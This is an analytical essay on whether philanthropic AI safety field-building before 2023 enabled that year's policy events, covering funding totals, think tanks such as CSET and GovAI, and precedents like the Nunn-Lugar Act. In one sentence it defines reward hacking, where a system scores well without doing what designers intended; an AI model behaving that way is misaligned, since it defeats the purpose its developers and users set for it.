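# Did a Decade of AI Safety Field-Building Prepare the Ground for 2023?

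## What happened in 2023 and what is claimed about earlier preparation

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe, such as human extinction. It grew out of the writing of a few people in the 2000s, and governments paid it little attention for most of its history. That changed within months in 2023. By the end of the year, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, the US president had issued an executive order on AI, and the British government had hosted an international summit on AI safety.

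One explanation for the speed is that the field had been preparing for about ten years. Donors had paid for institutes, fellowships, books and policy papers well before any official asked for them. People in the field call this field-building, which means spending on people, institutes, training and shared ideas so that a field exists before anyone needs it. The explanation is popular both with the field-builders and with those who think the field-builders should have stayed out of Washington, but how far it is true is much less clear.

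### The community and its main funder

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines more capable than people as a threat to humanity's survival. It also recounts how a later paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned such worries into five technical problems, including reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. People who work on AI ethics, including many of the safety community's critics, mostly study harms that existing systems already cause, such as biased decisions.

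Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, heavily influenced the field of AI safety. Many effective altruists consider humanity's survival one of the most important causes, and many of the field's early funders belong to the movement.

Open Philanthropy was the largest of the philanthropic funders. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It began supporting work on AI risk in 2015 and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, its chief executive, Alexander Berger (2024), described twelve programmes, including malaria prevention, housing reform and farm animal welfare. He called Open Philanthropy the largest funder of effective altruist organisations, but said that many of its programmes have little or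 nothing to do with the movement.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

The events that any explanation has to cover took eleven months.

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try free of charge.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months.
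- 24 April: The British government announced a taskforce on the most capable AI models, which it later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce.
- 1 May: Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of neural networks, said that he had left Google and could now speak freely about the dangers of AI.
- 16 May: Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most powerful models.
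- 30 May: The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Altman and hundreds of others signed it.
- 7 June: Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.
- 21 July: Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. Eight more joined on 12 September.
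- September: Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework for licensing advanced AI, and on the 13th the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of closed forums for senators, executives and researchers.
- 30 October: President Biden signed the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which among much else required developers of the largest models to report to the government.
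- 1–2 November: Delegates from 28 countries, China among them, and the European Union met at Bletchley Park and agreed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models.

The executive order covered more than the safety community's concerns. The White House's summary, *President Biden Issues Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), lists new standards for safety and security first, followed by privacy, civil rights, the interests of consumers and workers, and competition. Any contribution the safety community made was therefore to only part of the order.

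### The preparation claim

The preparation claim is that work done before 2023 let the AI safety community turn sudden public interest into policy. It leaves open what caused the interest and credits the earlier work only with what followed. It also covers several kinds of readiness, and the record could support some but not others.

The field's arguments had been in writing for years when reporters and officials began to ask why a chatbot's successors might endanger anyone. Whether people in 2023 drew on that writing is a separate question from whether it was any good. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical paper, disputes one of the field's two central arguments, that capable AI agents would tend to seek power, and holds that policy interest calls for a stronger case than the existing one. Even if the paper is right, the argument could have been ready in 2023,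 and officials could have acted on it.

It is harder to credit field-building with producing the spokespeople. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the scientists whose warnings drew the most attention in 2023, owed their standing to decades of research on neural networks, not to AI safety donors. Earlier work could have helped persuade such people, or supplied an organisation to collect their signatures and contact newspapers. Either would count as preparation, though more modest than producing the spokespeople themselves.

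The claimed preparation also includes research institutes, think-tank programmes and people with technical training already employed in or near government. GovAI, for example, is a research institute that studies how to govern AI. It started about ten years ago on the premise that AI would transform the world within decades, which GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls speculative at the time. It is much harder to show that someone in a post changed a decision than to establish when an institute was founded, and a list of who worked where does not show that anyone did.

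The last kind of readiness is having proposals specific enough for an official to copy. Two recur in the events of 2023. Licensing would require a developer to get government permission before training or releasing certain models. A compute threshold attaches legal duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The claim of earlier preparation is easiest to confirm or refute for proposals, because documents with dates and numbers are easier to trace than conversations.

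### Four meanings of "decisive"

Even someone who grants all of this may still be claiming very different things when they call the preparation decisive.

| Meaning | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for the attention | Without the earlier work, the public and officials would not have taken up the dangers of AI in 2023 | ChatGPT and its successors alarming people who had never met the community or its ideas |
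| Necessary for the policy | The attention would have come, but no executive order on AI and no summit | Officials already planning to act for reasons of their own |
| Making it come sooner | Much the same policy would have followed, later | Other events fixing the timetable |
| Steering its content | Policy would have come at about the same time, with different provisions | Company or security officials having originated the provisions on catastrophic risk |

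Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. An order on AI could have been certain by the autumn of 2023 whatever anyone had funded, and its rule on reporting large models could still be the work of people whom donors had supported for years. The preparation would then have been decisive for the order's content but had no effect on its timing.

ChatGPT is enough to explain why the public talked about AI in 2023, but it is a weaker explanation for why they talked about extinction, since cheating in schools, lost jobs and false information were all more immediate concerns. Earlier work may therefore have done little to increase the amount of discussion and more to direct it towards extinction.

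### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The most careful insider statement is in Open Philanthropy's review of 2023, which Berger published in March 2024. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's early commitment to AI safety had contributed to awareness of the risks and to first steps to reduce them. He cited the extinction statement, which a grantee had organised, and said that other grantees had contributed to the executive order, the British summit and a first dialogue on AI safety between American and Chinese scientists.

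Berger introduced these examples by saying that Open Philanthropy's funding had played a "(sometimes modest)" role in the year's developments. The same sentence covers a malaria vaccine, a Supreme Court ruling on farm animals and a set of housing laws, and he did not say for which developments the role was modest.

Berger's more precise claim, further down, is that without Open Philanthropy's efforts, fewer people with AI experience would have been in a position to help and "policymakers would have been slower to act". He did not say that there would have been no order, and he did not name a provision that a grantee wrote. He was the head of the organisation that had paid for the work, so his word that it helped is weak evidence.

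His concessions are better evidence, since he had no reason to invent them. He wrote that the degree of public interest had surprised Open Philanthropy, though the technical progress had not. A funder that had deliberately created the wave of interest would hardly have been surprised by it. He also thought that grantees were "well-prepared" for the policy debate and that his own organisation was less so. Between 2019 and 2022 its grants on global catastrophic risks, the portfolio that includes AI, had grown more than sevenfold while the programme staff had only doubled, and it could not take up all the opportunities that the new interest in AI brought. The field had also just lost another large donor, Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, which had promised money to some of the same organisations. Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in the same month that ChatGPT appeared.

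Supporters outside the funder went further. In *In Continued Defense Of Effective Altruism*, published in November 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander credited effective altruists with founding the field of AI safety and bringing it to the point where Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Bill Gates endorsed it. He also said they had helped the British government create its taskforce and had "probably" helped the Biden administration with its order, though he noted that he had no inside knowledge. His rule for inclusion was generous, since he counted any achievement that effective altruists had either funded or worked on. Meeting that rule shows that they were involved, but the events could all have happened anyway. He also claimed victory in the "PR war", citing a poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The poll did not measure what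 led voters to that view.

Critics make much the same causal claim but see the influence as harmful. In October 2023, Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics told him that the network was drawing lawmakers' attention away from harms AI already causes. Four days later, Lazzaro (2023), in Fortune's AI newsletter, described the funder as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". In 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* made a similar accusation. In the terms of the table, these critics mostly allege that the preparation steered the content.

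Admirers and opponents both report a large influence, but their agreement does not establish that there was one. Both sides gain from a high estimate, and much of the apparent agreement goes back to one piece of reporting. Lazzaro was passing on Bordelon's findings, and Alexander listed Politico's accusation among effective altruism's accomplishments. That reporting is most detailed about the Senate, whereas the order came from the White House. Berger (2025) noted in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* that the Senate's forums had led to no meaningful AI legislation in 2024.

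The funder has since changed the emphasis of its account. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025, lists philanthropic successes in AI safety. These include Cybench, a test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, public datasets on trends in AI, and training programmes and courses with thousands of participants. The list also includes some policy research, on controls built into computer chips and on protecting models from theft, but not the executive order or the extinction statement.

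This is not a retraction, because the funder offered the items as examples and was writing for prospective donors, to whom a widely used test is easier to show than a share of the credit for a presidential order. The government had also rescinded the order by then, on 20 January 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from NIST, the US standards institute. Open Philanthropy (2023) had given the Center for AI Safety an "exit grant", enough for about one more year of operation, in the same month the order was issued.

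Later statements nevertheless fit the pattern. The summary of biggest wins in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) credits the organisation with having "jumpstarted" the field from 2015 onwards and mentions no policy event of 2023. This is a different and safer claim than the one made in March 2024, because a donor can start a field that never influences a government. The letter also draws the general lesson that early bets compound, and the organisation is now putting far more money behind that lesson. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building are on course to exceed $1 billion in 2026, partly in the hope that groups it funds now will be ready to use larger sums later.

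## The reasoning behind preparing before governments were interested

Funding policy work years before any government wants it makes sense if governments tend to act suddenly and choose from ideas that already exist. A well-known theory in political science describes governments in roughly this way, and Open Philanthropy also had a historical example, a 1991 law on Soviet nuclear weapons. The theory and the example support different versions of the claim that preparation helps, and neither shows how often such spending works.

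### Kingdon's three streams

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He described three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream contains the issues that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains ideas and solutions, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone has asked. The political stream covers conditions such as the national mood.

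Occasionally a policy window opens, and for a short time someone can join the three streams of problems, policies and politics. Kingdon called people who do this policy entrepreneurs. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, says they put time, energy and resources into a change they want, and succeed by connecting their preferred solution to a problem people are already discussing. This is possible because most problems are ambiguous. Officials could treat ChatGPT as a copyright problem or as a human extinction problem, and each would call for a different law.

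If Kingdon is right, preparation should have little effect on whether a window opens, which depends mostly on events, but more effect on which solution officials adopt. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) similarly defines adoption as selecting one idea from competing alternatives.

However, a policy window can close with nothing done if no usable solution is at hand. Preparation could then determine whether any policy is made, but only if nobody else has a proposal. That is hard to believe of AI in 2023, when companies and officials were writing their own proposals.

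The theory is also easy to apply. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they report a complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on its definitions. In hindsight, almost any law looks like a meeting of streams. The theory's fit with 2023 is therefore weak evidence for the preparation claim, though the theory is useful for deciding where to look.

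### The Nunn-Lugar Act

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI policy programme, explained its grants in *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020). He began with the collapse of the Soviet Union, which had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons and over a million people working at nuclear facilities. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a Prevention of Proliferation Task Force. Ashton Carter of Harvard and others wrote its report, *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, on how control of the weapons could break down.

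Carnegie's president arranged for the researchers to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar shortly before publication. The senators then introduced a bill that Carter had helped draft. *The Nunn-Lugar program* recounts that the resulting law let the Defense Department transfer up to $400 million to securing and dismantling the weapons. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

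Nunn gave the report much of the credit. In remarks from 1995 in the Clinton White House archive, he recalled that he and Representative Les Aspin had dropped an earlier proposal in late September 1991 for lack of support. He said Carter's report then had an "astounding effect", and within about a month the senators had the backing they needed. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012) wrote that the report led to the Act, while the MacArthur Foundation claims only that its grantees "helped seed support" for new policies. The Commonwealth Club, a public-affairs forum, goes further than both foundations and credits the whole approach to a Harvard-Stanford team funded mainly by Carnegie.

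All of these sources either took part in the events or had reason to admire them. Soskis (2013) gives a more detached account in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, which reviews the participants' recollections, the foundations' reports and the academic literature. Open Philanthropy hosts the report, so it is not wholly independent of AI safety field-building, but its conclusion is less flattering to donors than Muehlhauser's account.

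Soskis describes the failed Nunn-Aspin proposal as a kind of control for Carter's influence. Many of its provisions passed a few weeks later, after he had briefed the senators, and several opponents changed their votes. But it is a poor control, because the briefing was not the only difference. Lugar had joined in the meantime and made the effort bipartisan, and the earlier proposal had suffered from looking like humanitarian aid. Soviet officials had also come to Washington to ask for help. Sara Kutchesfahani, whose dissertation is one of Soskis's sources, credits them more than anyone with giving the senators a sense of crisis.

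Nunn was worried about the weapons before he saw the report. Soskis therefore thought that a similar law might have passed without philanthropy, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed may have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet Union was about to break up. Soskis left open how much of the report's content ended up in the law. The precedent is therefore good evidence that preparation can speed up a policy, but poor evidence that it shapes the policy's content, which is the effect Kingdon's theory would predict.

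The report came out about three months after the failed coup of August 1991 set off the crisis, so it had not been finished years earlier. But the foundations already had a group of experts who knew the subject and could reach senators. Carnegie had started its programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and this longer investment is the closest parallel to AI field-building. Unfortunately, Soskis found that his sources covered this part least well.

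Some of these experts later ran the policy. Carter and William Perry, a Stanford professor on the same team, took senior posts at the Defense Department under President Clinton. A U.S. Department of War history lists others, including Carter's assistant at Harvard, who took charge of the programme. Whether the programme deserved its reputation is a separate dispute, in which the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked it as wasteful and dangerous.

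### Funding people before knowing which policies to want

Muehlhauser said in a footnote that he was using the precedent only as an example of technology governance having a large effect, and he did not claim that the risks from AI resembled those from loose warheads. He acknowledged that while nobody in Washington wanted stray Soviet warheads, he did not know which AI policies would help. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might let countries with lower safety standards take the lead.

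He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. It can ruin the case for a grant even when the grant is likely to achieve its goal. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected benefit is 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 each. If the 40% is instead split into a 25% chance of 100 units of benefit and a 15% chance of 100 units of harm, the expected benefit falls to 10 units and the cost of each rises to $100,000.

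Open Philanthropy's priorities followed from this:

- research on how AI might develop and which policy goals would do good, such as GovAI's
- research and advocacy for the few goals it already favoured, such as better ways to be confident that an advanced system will behave as intended
- broad field-building, through scholarships, career advice, institutions and professional networks
- training and advice for governments and companies

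Muehlhauser added that he had no concrete list of the goals he favoured, because his views were still changing. In Kingdon's terms, Open Philanthropy was paying for future policy entrepreneurs before it knew what they should propose. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty about whether a policy would help or harm, but in 2020 the funder had no set of policies ready for when a policy window opened.

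Muehlhauser (2021), in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, was franker about how hard it was to spend the money. The first bottleneck was a shortage of people. He put the number of committed longtermists, who see affecting the long-run future as a moral priority, at a few thousand worldwide, and very few of them had the skills for AI policy. The second was that nobody knew clearly enough which goals were worth pursuing. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced colleagues, he thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier. The third was that research to settle the question was hard to delegate to people who were not already longtermists.

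He advised individuals to build credibility and experience for an "AI crunch time", a period of one to twenty years in which people would make the most important decisions about AI. He guessed that if it came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Political interest rose in 2023, two years before that range began, when many people who might have followed his advice were still early in their careers. He could reasonably reply that crunch time had not begun, since he was forecasting when people would make the decisive choices, not when AI would first attract political attention.

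### When experts influence policy

Kingdon's theory does not explain why officials listen to some experts and not others. Scholars have tried to explain this by studying epistemic communities, which are networks of experts with shared beliefs and a recognised claim to policy-relevant knowledge. The best-known case in arms control is the political scientist Emanuel Adler's 1992 study of the origins of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

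American scientists and strategists had argued since around 1960 that missile defences could make nuclear war more likely. A country that expected to shoot down a retaliatory strike might be readier to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The experts took the argument to American officials and Soviet scientists, and the two governments eventually agreed to limit such defences. Adler's case is better evidence than Nunn-Lugar that experts can shape the content of a policy, because defending one's cities sounds harmless and politicians were unlikely to see the danger by themselves.

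In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), Belfield applied the concept to AI. He took five conditions for influence from the political scientist Mai'a Cross and judged that AI researchers largely met them. His "AI community" was much wider than the AI safety community and included campaigners against autonomous weapons and Google employees who opposed a military contract. The conditions can still serve as a rough test of the safety community's position in 2023.

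| Condition | Belfield's judgement in 2020 | The safety community in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and prominent | Met, though novelty would fade | Clearly met after ChatGPT |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met | Met, but company executives had access too |
| There are respected data, and the experts' goals suit existing institutions | Mostly met, for example by data on biased systems | Doubtful for extinction, which nobody could measure |
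| The experts act early or in a technocratic phase | Met, though this would become harder | Met for the executive order, less so in the Senate |
| The experts are credible and more united than their rivals | Met in pressing for concern about AI's effects | Credible, but divided on what to do |

Belfield expected the window of influence to shrink as the subject became more familiar and more partisan. He made an exception for technical breakthroughs such as language models, which might keep creating new policy problems. In 2023, those new problems mattered more than the subject's growing familiarity and partisanship.

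The doubtful entry on data helps explain what officials could use. No one could give them a measured probability of catastrophe, but they could work with a numerical compute threshold.

The community was far more united about the danger than about the remedy. The March letter's signatories asked for a pause, Altman asked for licensing, and the May statement included no policy proposal. Researchers in AI ethics, who had their own claim to expertise, disputed the emphasis on extinction. In *Who Is a Stream?*, Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) associate epistemic communities with the problem stream and a different kind of group, instrument constituencies, with the promotion of particular solutions. A community can thus persuade officials that a problem is serious and still have little say in what they do about it.

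### Precedents that worked

Nunn-Lugar appears in Muehlhauser's essay, and the missile treaty in textbooks, because they succeeded. Donors have presumably paid for many task forces that never got a chance to influence policy, and few people write histories of those. Nunn-Lugar is unusual even among documented cases, since Soskis found the questions about its impact better resolved than those in his other case studies. It shows what philanthropy can do at its best, but it helps little in estimating how likely such efforts are to succeed.

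The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots is a less successful example from within AI. It began in 2013 to seek an international ban on weapons that select and kill targets without human control. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, published an open letter on such weapons that 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed. Governments began formal discussions at the United Nations. Belfield thought the campaigners had put the subject firmly on the international agenda, but despite seven years of preparation, credible experts and access to diplomats, they had no ban by 2020. He noted that earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions had looked similar at the same stage, so this one could still have succeeded later.

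Muehlhauser's answer to this kind of objection was that Open Philanthropy practised hits-based giving, in which a few very large successes justify many failures. He accepted that it might never fund anything in AI governance as effective as the work behind Nunn-Lugar. This is a fair defence of taking risks, but it still needs some estimate of how often the hits come, which a list of successes cannot provide. His own uncertainty about whether grants would do good or harm also applies to the hits, and a grant that changes a major law in the wrong direction is worse than one that fails.

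### Capacity-building in 2026

The argument continues under the name of capacity-building, which at Coefficient Giving means increasing the number of talented people who work to prevent global catastrophes. The team responsible gave away more than $150 million in 2025, and in 2026 it had 11 staff, a third of the organisation's grantmakers on AI. Supporters argue that someone who spends a short time persuading an equally able friend to take up the work for life has added a whole career and given up only a little of their own. Some think many recent recruits to technical and policy organisations would do more good by running programmes that bring in others.

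The case made in 2026 is more confident than Muehlhauser's. He recommended building up people partly because nobody knew which policies to pursue, while the later case rests on evidence that programmes change careers. In 2023 the funder surveyed 329 people, most of them already working on catastrophic risks or likely to do so, about what had most influenced their career paths. Sixty per cent named a programme or organisation that the team funded among their top four influences. University groups came first, at 25%, followed by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, at 20%.

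The funder chose respondents who had entered the field or seemed likely to, so the figures leave out people who attended the same groups and went into other fields. The figures also do not show how many respondents would have entered the field anyway. The survey is reasonable evidence that donors can help bring people into a field, but it did not measure whether those people changed any government's decision.

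## The funding and the research institutes founded before 2023

Spending on AI safety grew from less than $2 million in 2014 to tens of millions of dollars a year by the early 2020s. Most of the people this money supported did technical research. Policy work got comparatively little until 2019, when Open Philanthropy funded a new think tank at Georgetown University, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

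### Spending from 2014 to 2022

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), published by the Centre for Effective Altruism, estimated that the field spent $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016. In 2014, almost all the work took place at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). By 2016, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes.

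Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015, almost six times what the whole field had spent the year before. The institute passed the money on as research grants, which led to many new small technical projects in 2016. Total spending doubled that year, but budgets for strategy research grew by only about 20%. The 2017 estimate came with a warning that this could leave gaps later, including in guidance for policymakers. Few organisations did much outreach, because they were afraid of framing the issue badly.

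Larger donors followed. The table gives rough totals up to the end of 2022, mostly from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a tally of the grants in the funders' databases.

| Donor | Amount for AI safety by the end of 2022 | Examples of what it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | $10 million | Research grants through the Future of Life Institute |
| Open Philanthropy | About $290 million | CSET, university research centres, a grant to OpenAI |
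| Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $23 million | Mostly smaller grants to nonprofits |
| FTX Future Fund | $20 million to $32 million | $5 million to Ought, a research nonprofit, and $250,000 for a survey of AI researchers |
| Cryptocurrency donors to MIRI | About $20 million | MIRI's general work |

The tally puts Open Philanthropy's funding at $336 million, including $46 million in 2023, which leaves about $290 million for earlier years. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic history of these donors by Campos and Schiff, gives a similar total of $330 million by 2023. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which granted about $53 million for AI safety from 2019 onwards. More than half of that, $30 million, came in 2023, after ChatGPT's release.

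The tally lists $20 million from the FTX Future Fund by June 2022 and $32 million by August. Both figures may be too high, because the fund collapsed and may not have paid everything it had promised.

These rows add up to roughly $370 million over eight years, though the true figure could easily be tens of millions higher or lower. They leave out many small donations and what AI companies spent on their own safety teams, which was about $32 million a year according to the tally.

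They also leave out the largest gift, cryptocurrency worth $665 million on paper, which the Future of Life Institute received in 2021. One reader who commented on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* guessed that the institute might get $300 million by selling it and would spend that over ten years. Another suspected that the institute did not know how to spend it. If both were right, the organisation that published the pause letter was by far the richest in the field, but had spent little of its wealth on preparing for 2023.

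### How the money compares with other fields

Philanthropists spent between $9 billion and $15 billion on mitigating climate change in 2023, according to Coefficient Giving. That is at least 24 times what all the donors in the table gave to AI safety in eight years. Governments could also easily outspend the field once they took an interest. The £100 million that Britain promised its taskforce in April 2023 was about a third of the eight-year total.

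Coefficient Giving itself estimated a smaller gap, with climate philanthropy in 2023 about 20 times as large as philanthropy for AI safety and security in 2024. This implies at least $450 million for AI safety and security that year, but the tally includes only $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy and $13.2 million from Tallinn's fund. The two figures must cover different things, which is a reason to distrust any exact ratio.

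AI safety donors therefore did not gain influence by outspending everyone else. If their money mattered, it was most likely because few others were paying people to think about advanced AI and government, so even a modest institute could stand out. Critics who describe a billionaire's network in Washington are right that one funder dominated the field, but the field was small.

### Few grants for policy before 2020

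Open Philanthropy's money was also concentrated among a few recipients. Its median AI safety grant was about $257,000, but a handful of very large grants raised the average to $1.67 million. CSET, a national security think tank, received about $102 million between 2019 and 2021. OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and later released ChatGPT, received $30 million in 2017. The funder's own labels suggest that the tally includes both. If so, they received almost half of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money before 2023.

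Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2020 at least partly for their effect on AI governance. He guessed that 22 had gone almost entirely to such work, and 14 of those 22 dated from 2020. Apart from CSET, Open Philanthropy's programme of policy grants was about two years old when ChatGPT appeared. Preparation on the policy side had lasted closer to four years, rather than the ten that both supporters and critics describe.

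### About 400 people in 2022

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* estimated that in 2022 about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 100 on non-technical work, including policy. The author estimated the number at each organisation from staff pages, publications and LinkedIn, and the ranges are wide. The estimates for non-technical organisations add up to 86 people, with a range of 41 to 203.

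Even the figure of 86 may be too high. A commenter, who estimated about 55, objected that CSET "isn't focused on AI safety" and that other institutes on the list had fewer relevant staff than the author thought. The author lowered several numbers but kept ten people for CSET, after counting more than 20 publications there that year, about half of them related to AI governance. A fair estimate for the non-technical side is 50 to 100 people worldwide, some of whom worked on forecasting or grantmaking rather than policy.

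Many of their organisations were also very young. Of the 18 technical research groups the author dated, nine had started in 2021 or 2022. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), by the same author, estimated that the field had 600 technical staff, double the number in 2022, and 500 non-technical staff, five times the number in 2022. This suggests that the field built most of its policy capacity after governments became interested.

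### CSET

The best evidence that anyone deliberately prepared for a moment like 2023 is a grant page from 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* explains why the funder was giving $55 million over five years to start CSET. Open Philanthropy expected demands for government action to become more frequent if AI kept progressing quickly. It thought such action could do great good or harm, depending on details nobody could yet foresee, so policymakers would need good advice. Open Philanthropy wrote this four years before the Senate hearings, so hindsight cannot have shaped it.

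On the same page, the funder worried that heavy government involvement in AI, and regulation in particular, "could be premature and might be harmful at this time", which shows that it was not preparing to regulate AI. One risk it saw in the grant was that CSET would attract government attention too early, but it trusted CSET to be careful about this.

CSET's field was AI and national security. Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the US intelligence community's research agency. The first researchers included:

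- William Hannas, who had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA
- Ben Buchanan, a scholar of cybersecurity and statecraft
- Helen Toner, who had studied the Chinese AI industry in Beijing after working at Open Philanthropy
- Michael Sulmeyer, who had directed Harvard's Cyber Security Project

Open Philanthropy thought Matheny was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. It also thought national security officials tended to equate a technological lead with safety, and it hoped CSET would correct this. A country that leads in AI can still suffer an accident or start an arms race that makes accidents more likely. Concern about catastrophe was therefore part of why Open Philanthropy funded CSET and valued Matheny as its leader, but CSET was free to study many other subjects.

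CSET had published more than 120 reports by the time of its 2021 grant. *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, an article in Georgetown's student newspaper, The Hoya, lists military AI, robotics patents and small data among their subjects. Not all of this work was about catastrophic risk. Other funders gave money for a similar purpose. The Hewlett Foundation gave CSET $2 million in 2019 to study AI and cybersecurity, including the risk of accidents in cyber operations (*Georgetown University*), and another $3 million in March 2022.

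Sources differ slightly on the 2021 funding. Open Philanthropy's database lists $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August, while The Hoya and Politico report a single grant of $42 million. With the $55 million from 2019, the total is about $102 million by the database's figures and $97 million by the news reports.

Open Philanthropy had said in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support for CSET if Matheny left. After he left for the White House, it renewed the funding under his successor, Dewey Murdick, so its support evidently no longer depended on Matheny alone.

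*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that in September 2023 Murdick testified to a Senate subcommittee about the long-term risks of AI. CSET's spokesperson told Politico that some of its researchers also stressed the harms AI was already causing. The hearing shows that senators would listen to CSET, which is what Open Philanthropy had paid for, but it does not link any CSET report to a provision of a law or order.

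### Smaller institutes

GovAI was much smaller. It grew out of a group at Yale that was paying its members little or nothing in early 2017. Open Philanthropy then funded the group's leader, the political scientist Allan Dafoe, at Yale and later at Oxford, and supported GovAI itself in 2020. By 2022 GovAI had about ten researchers, and before 2023 it mainly produced research. Its researchers were in place before ChatGPT, but the most relevant paper they helped write, on regulating frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time), came out in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT's release.

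The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank in London, advises the British government on extreme risks. In 2021 it published *Future Proof*, a report with recommendations on AI, biosecurity and how government manages risk. Under Kingdon's theory, this kind of preparation would help, since the proposals were in print two years before Britain announced its summit. But the report's earlier date doesn't show that it influenced policy, and advice to officials leaves little public record.

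The Center for AI Safety and Epoch were both founded in 2022. The Center for AI Safety had about ten people, who mainly did technical research, and received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy late that year. Its best-known contribution in 2023 was the extinction statement, which depended more on contacts and good judgement about wording than on research. Since an organisation less than two years old could produce the statement, it is weak evidence that long preparation was valuable.

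Epoch collects data on trends in AI, including how much computation developers use to train their models. It had about four staff in 2022. Coefficient Giving reports that the British government has cited Epoch's work, but does not give the year. Companies have little commercial reason to publish such data, so Epoch probably gave officials information they would not otherwise have had in usable form. It therefore supports the case for philanthropy more strongly than its size or age suggests.

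The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank in Washington, was well established before AI safety donors arrived. In 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy gave it grants for the work of Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy. Danzig's report *Technology Roulette* argued that pursuing technological superiority does not by itself make a country secure. Open Philanthropy paid for outreach about the report and then cited it among its reasons for founding CSET. The report's influence on the government is much harder to see than its influence on the funder. Paul Scharre, a CNAS researcher whose work Open Philanthropy funded in 2020, later advocated licensing for advanced AI.

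### RAND's grants in 2023

RAND, a large research organisation that has advised the US government since the 1940s, is a harder case. Its earlier work on AI included a 2018 report on AI and nuclear war, and Open Philanthropy made a grant in 2020 for one of RAND's researchers. But the large gifts all came in 2023, after Matheny became RAND's head in July 2022.

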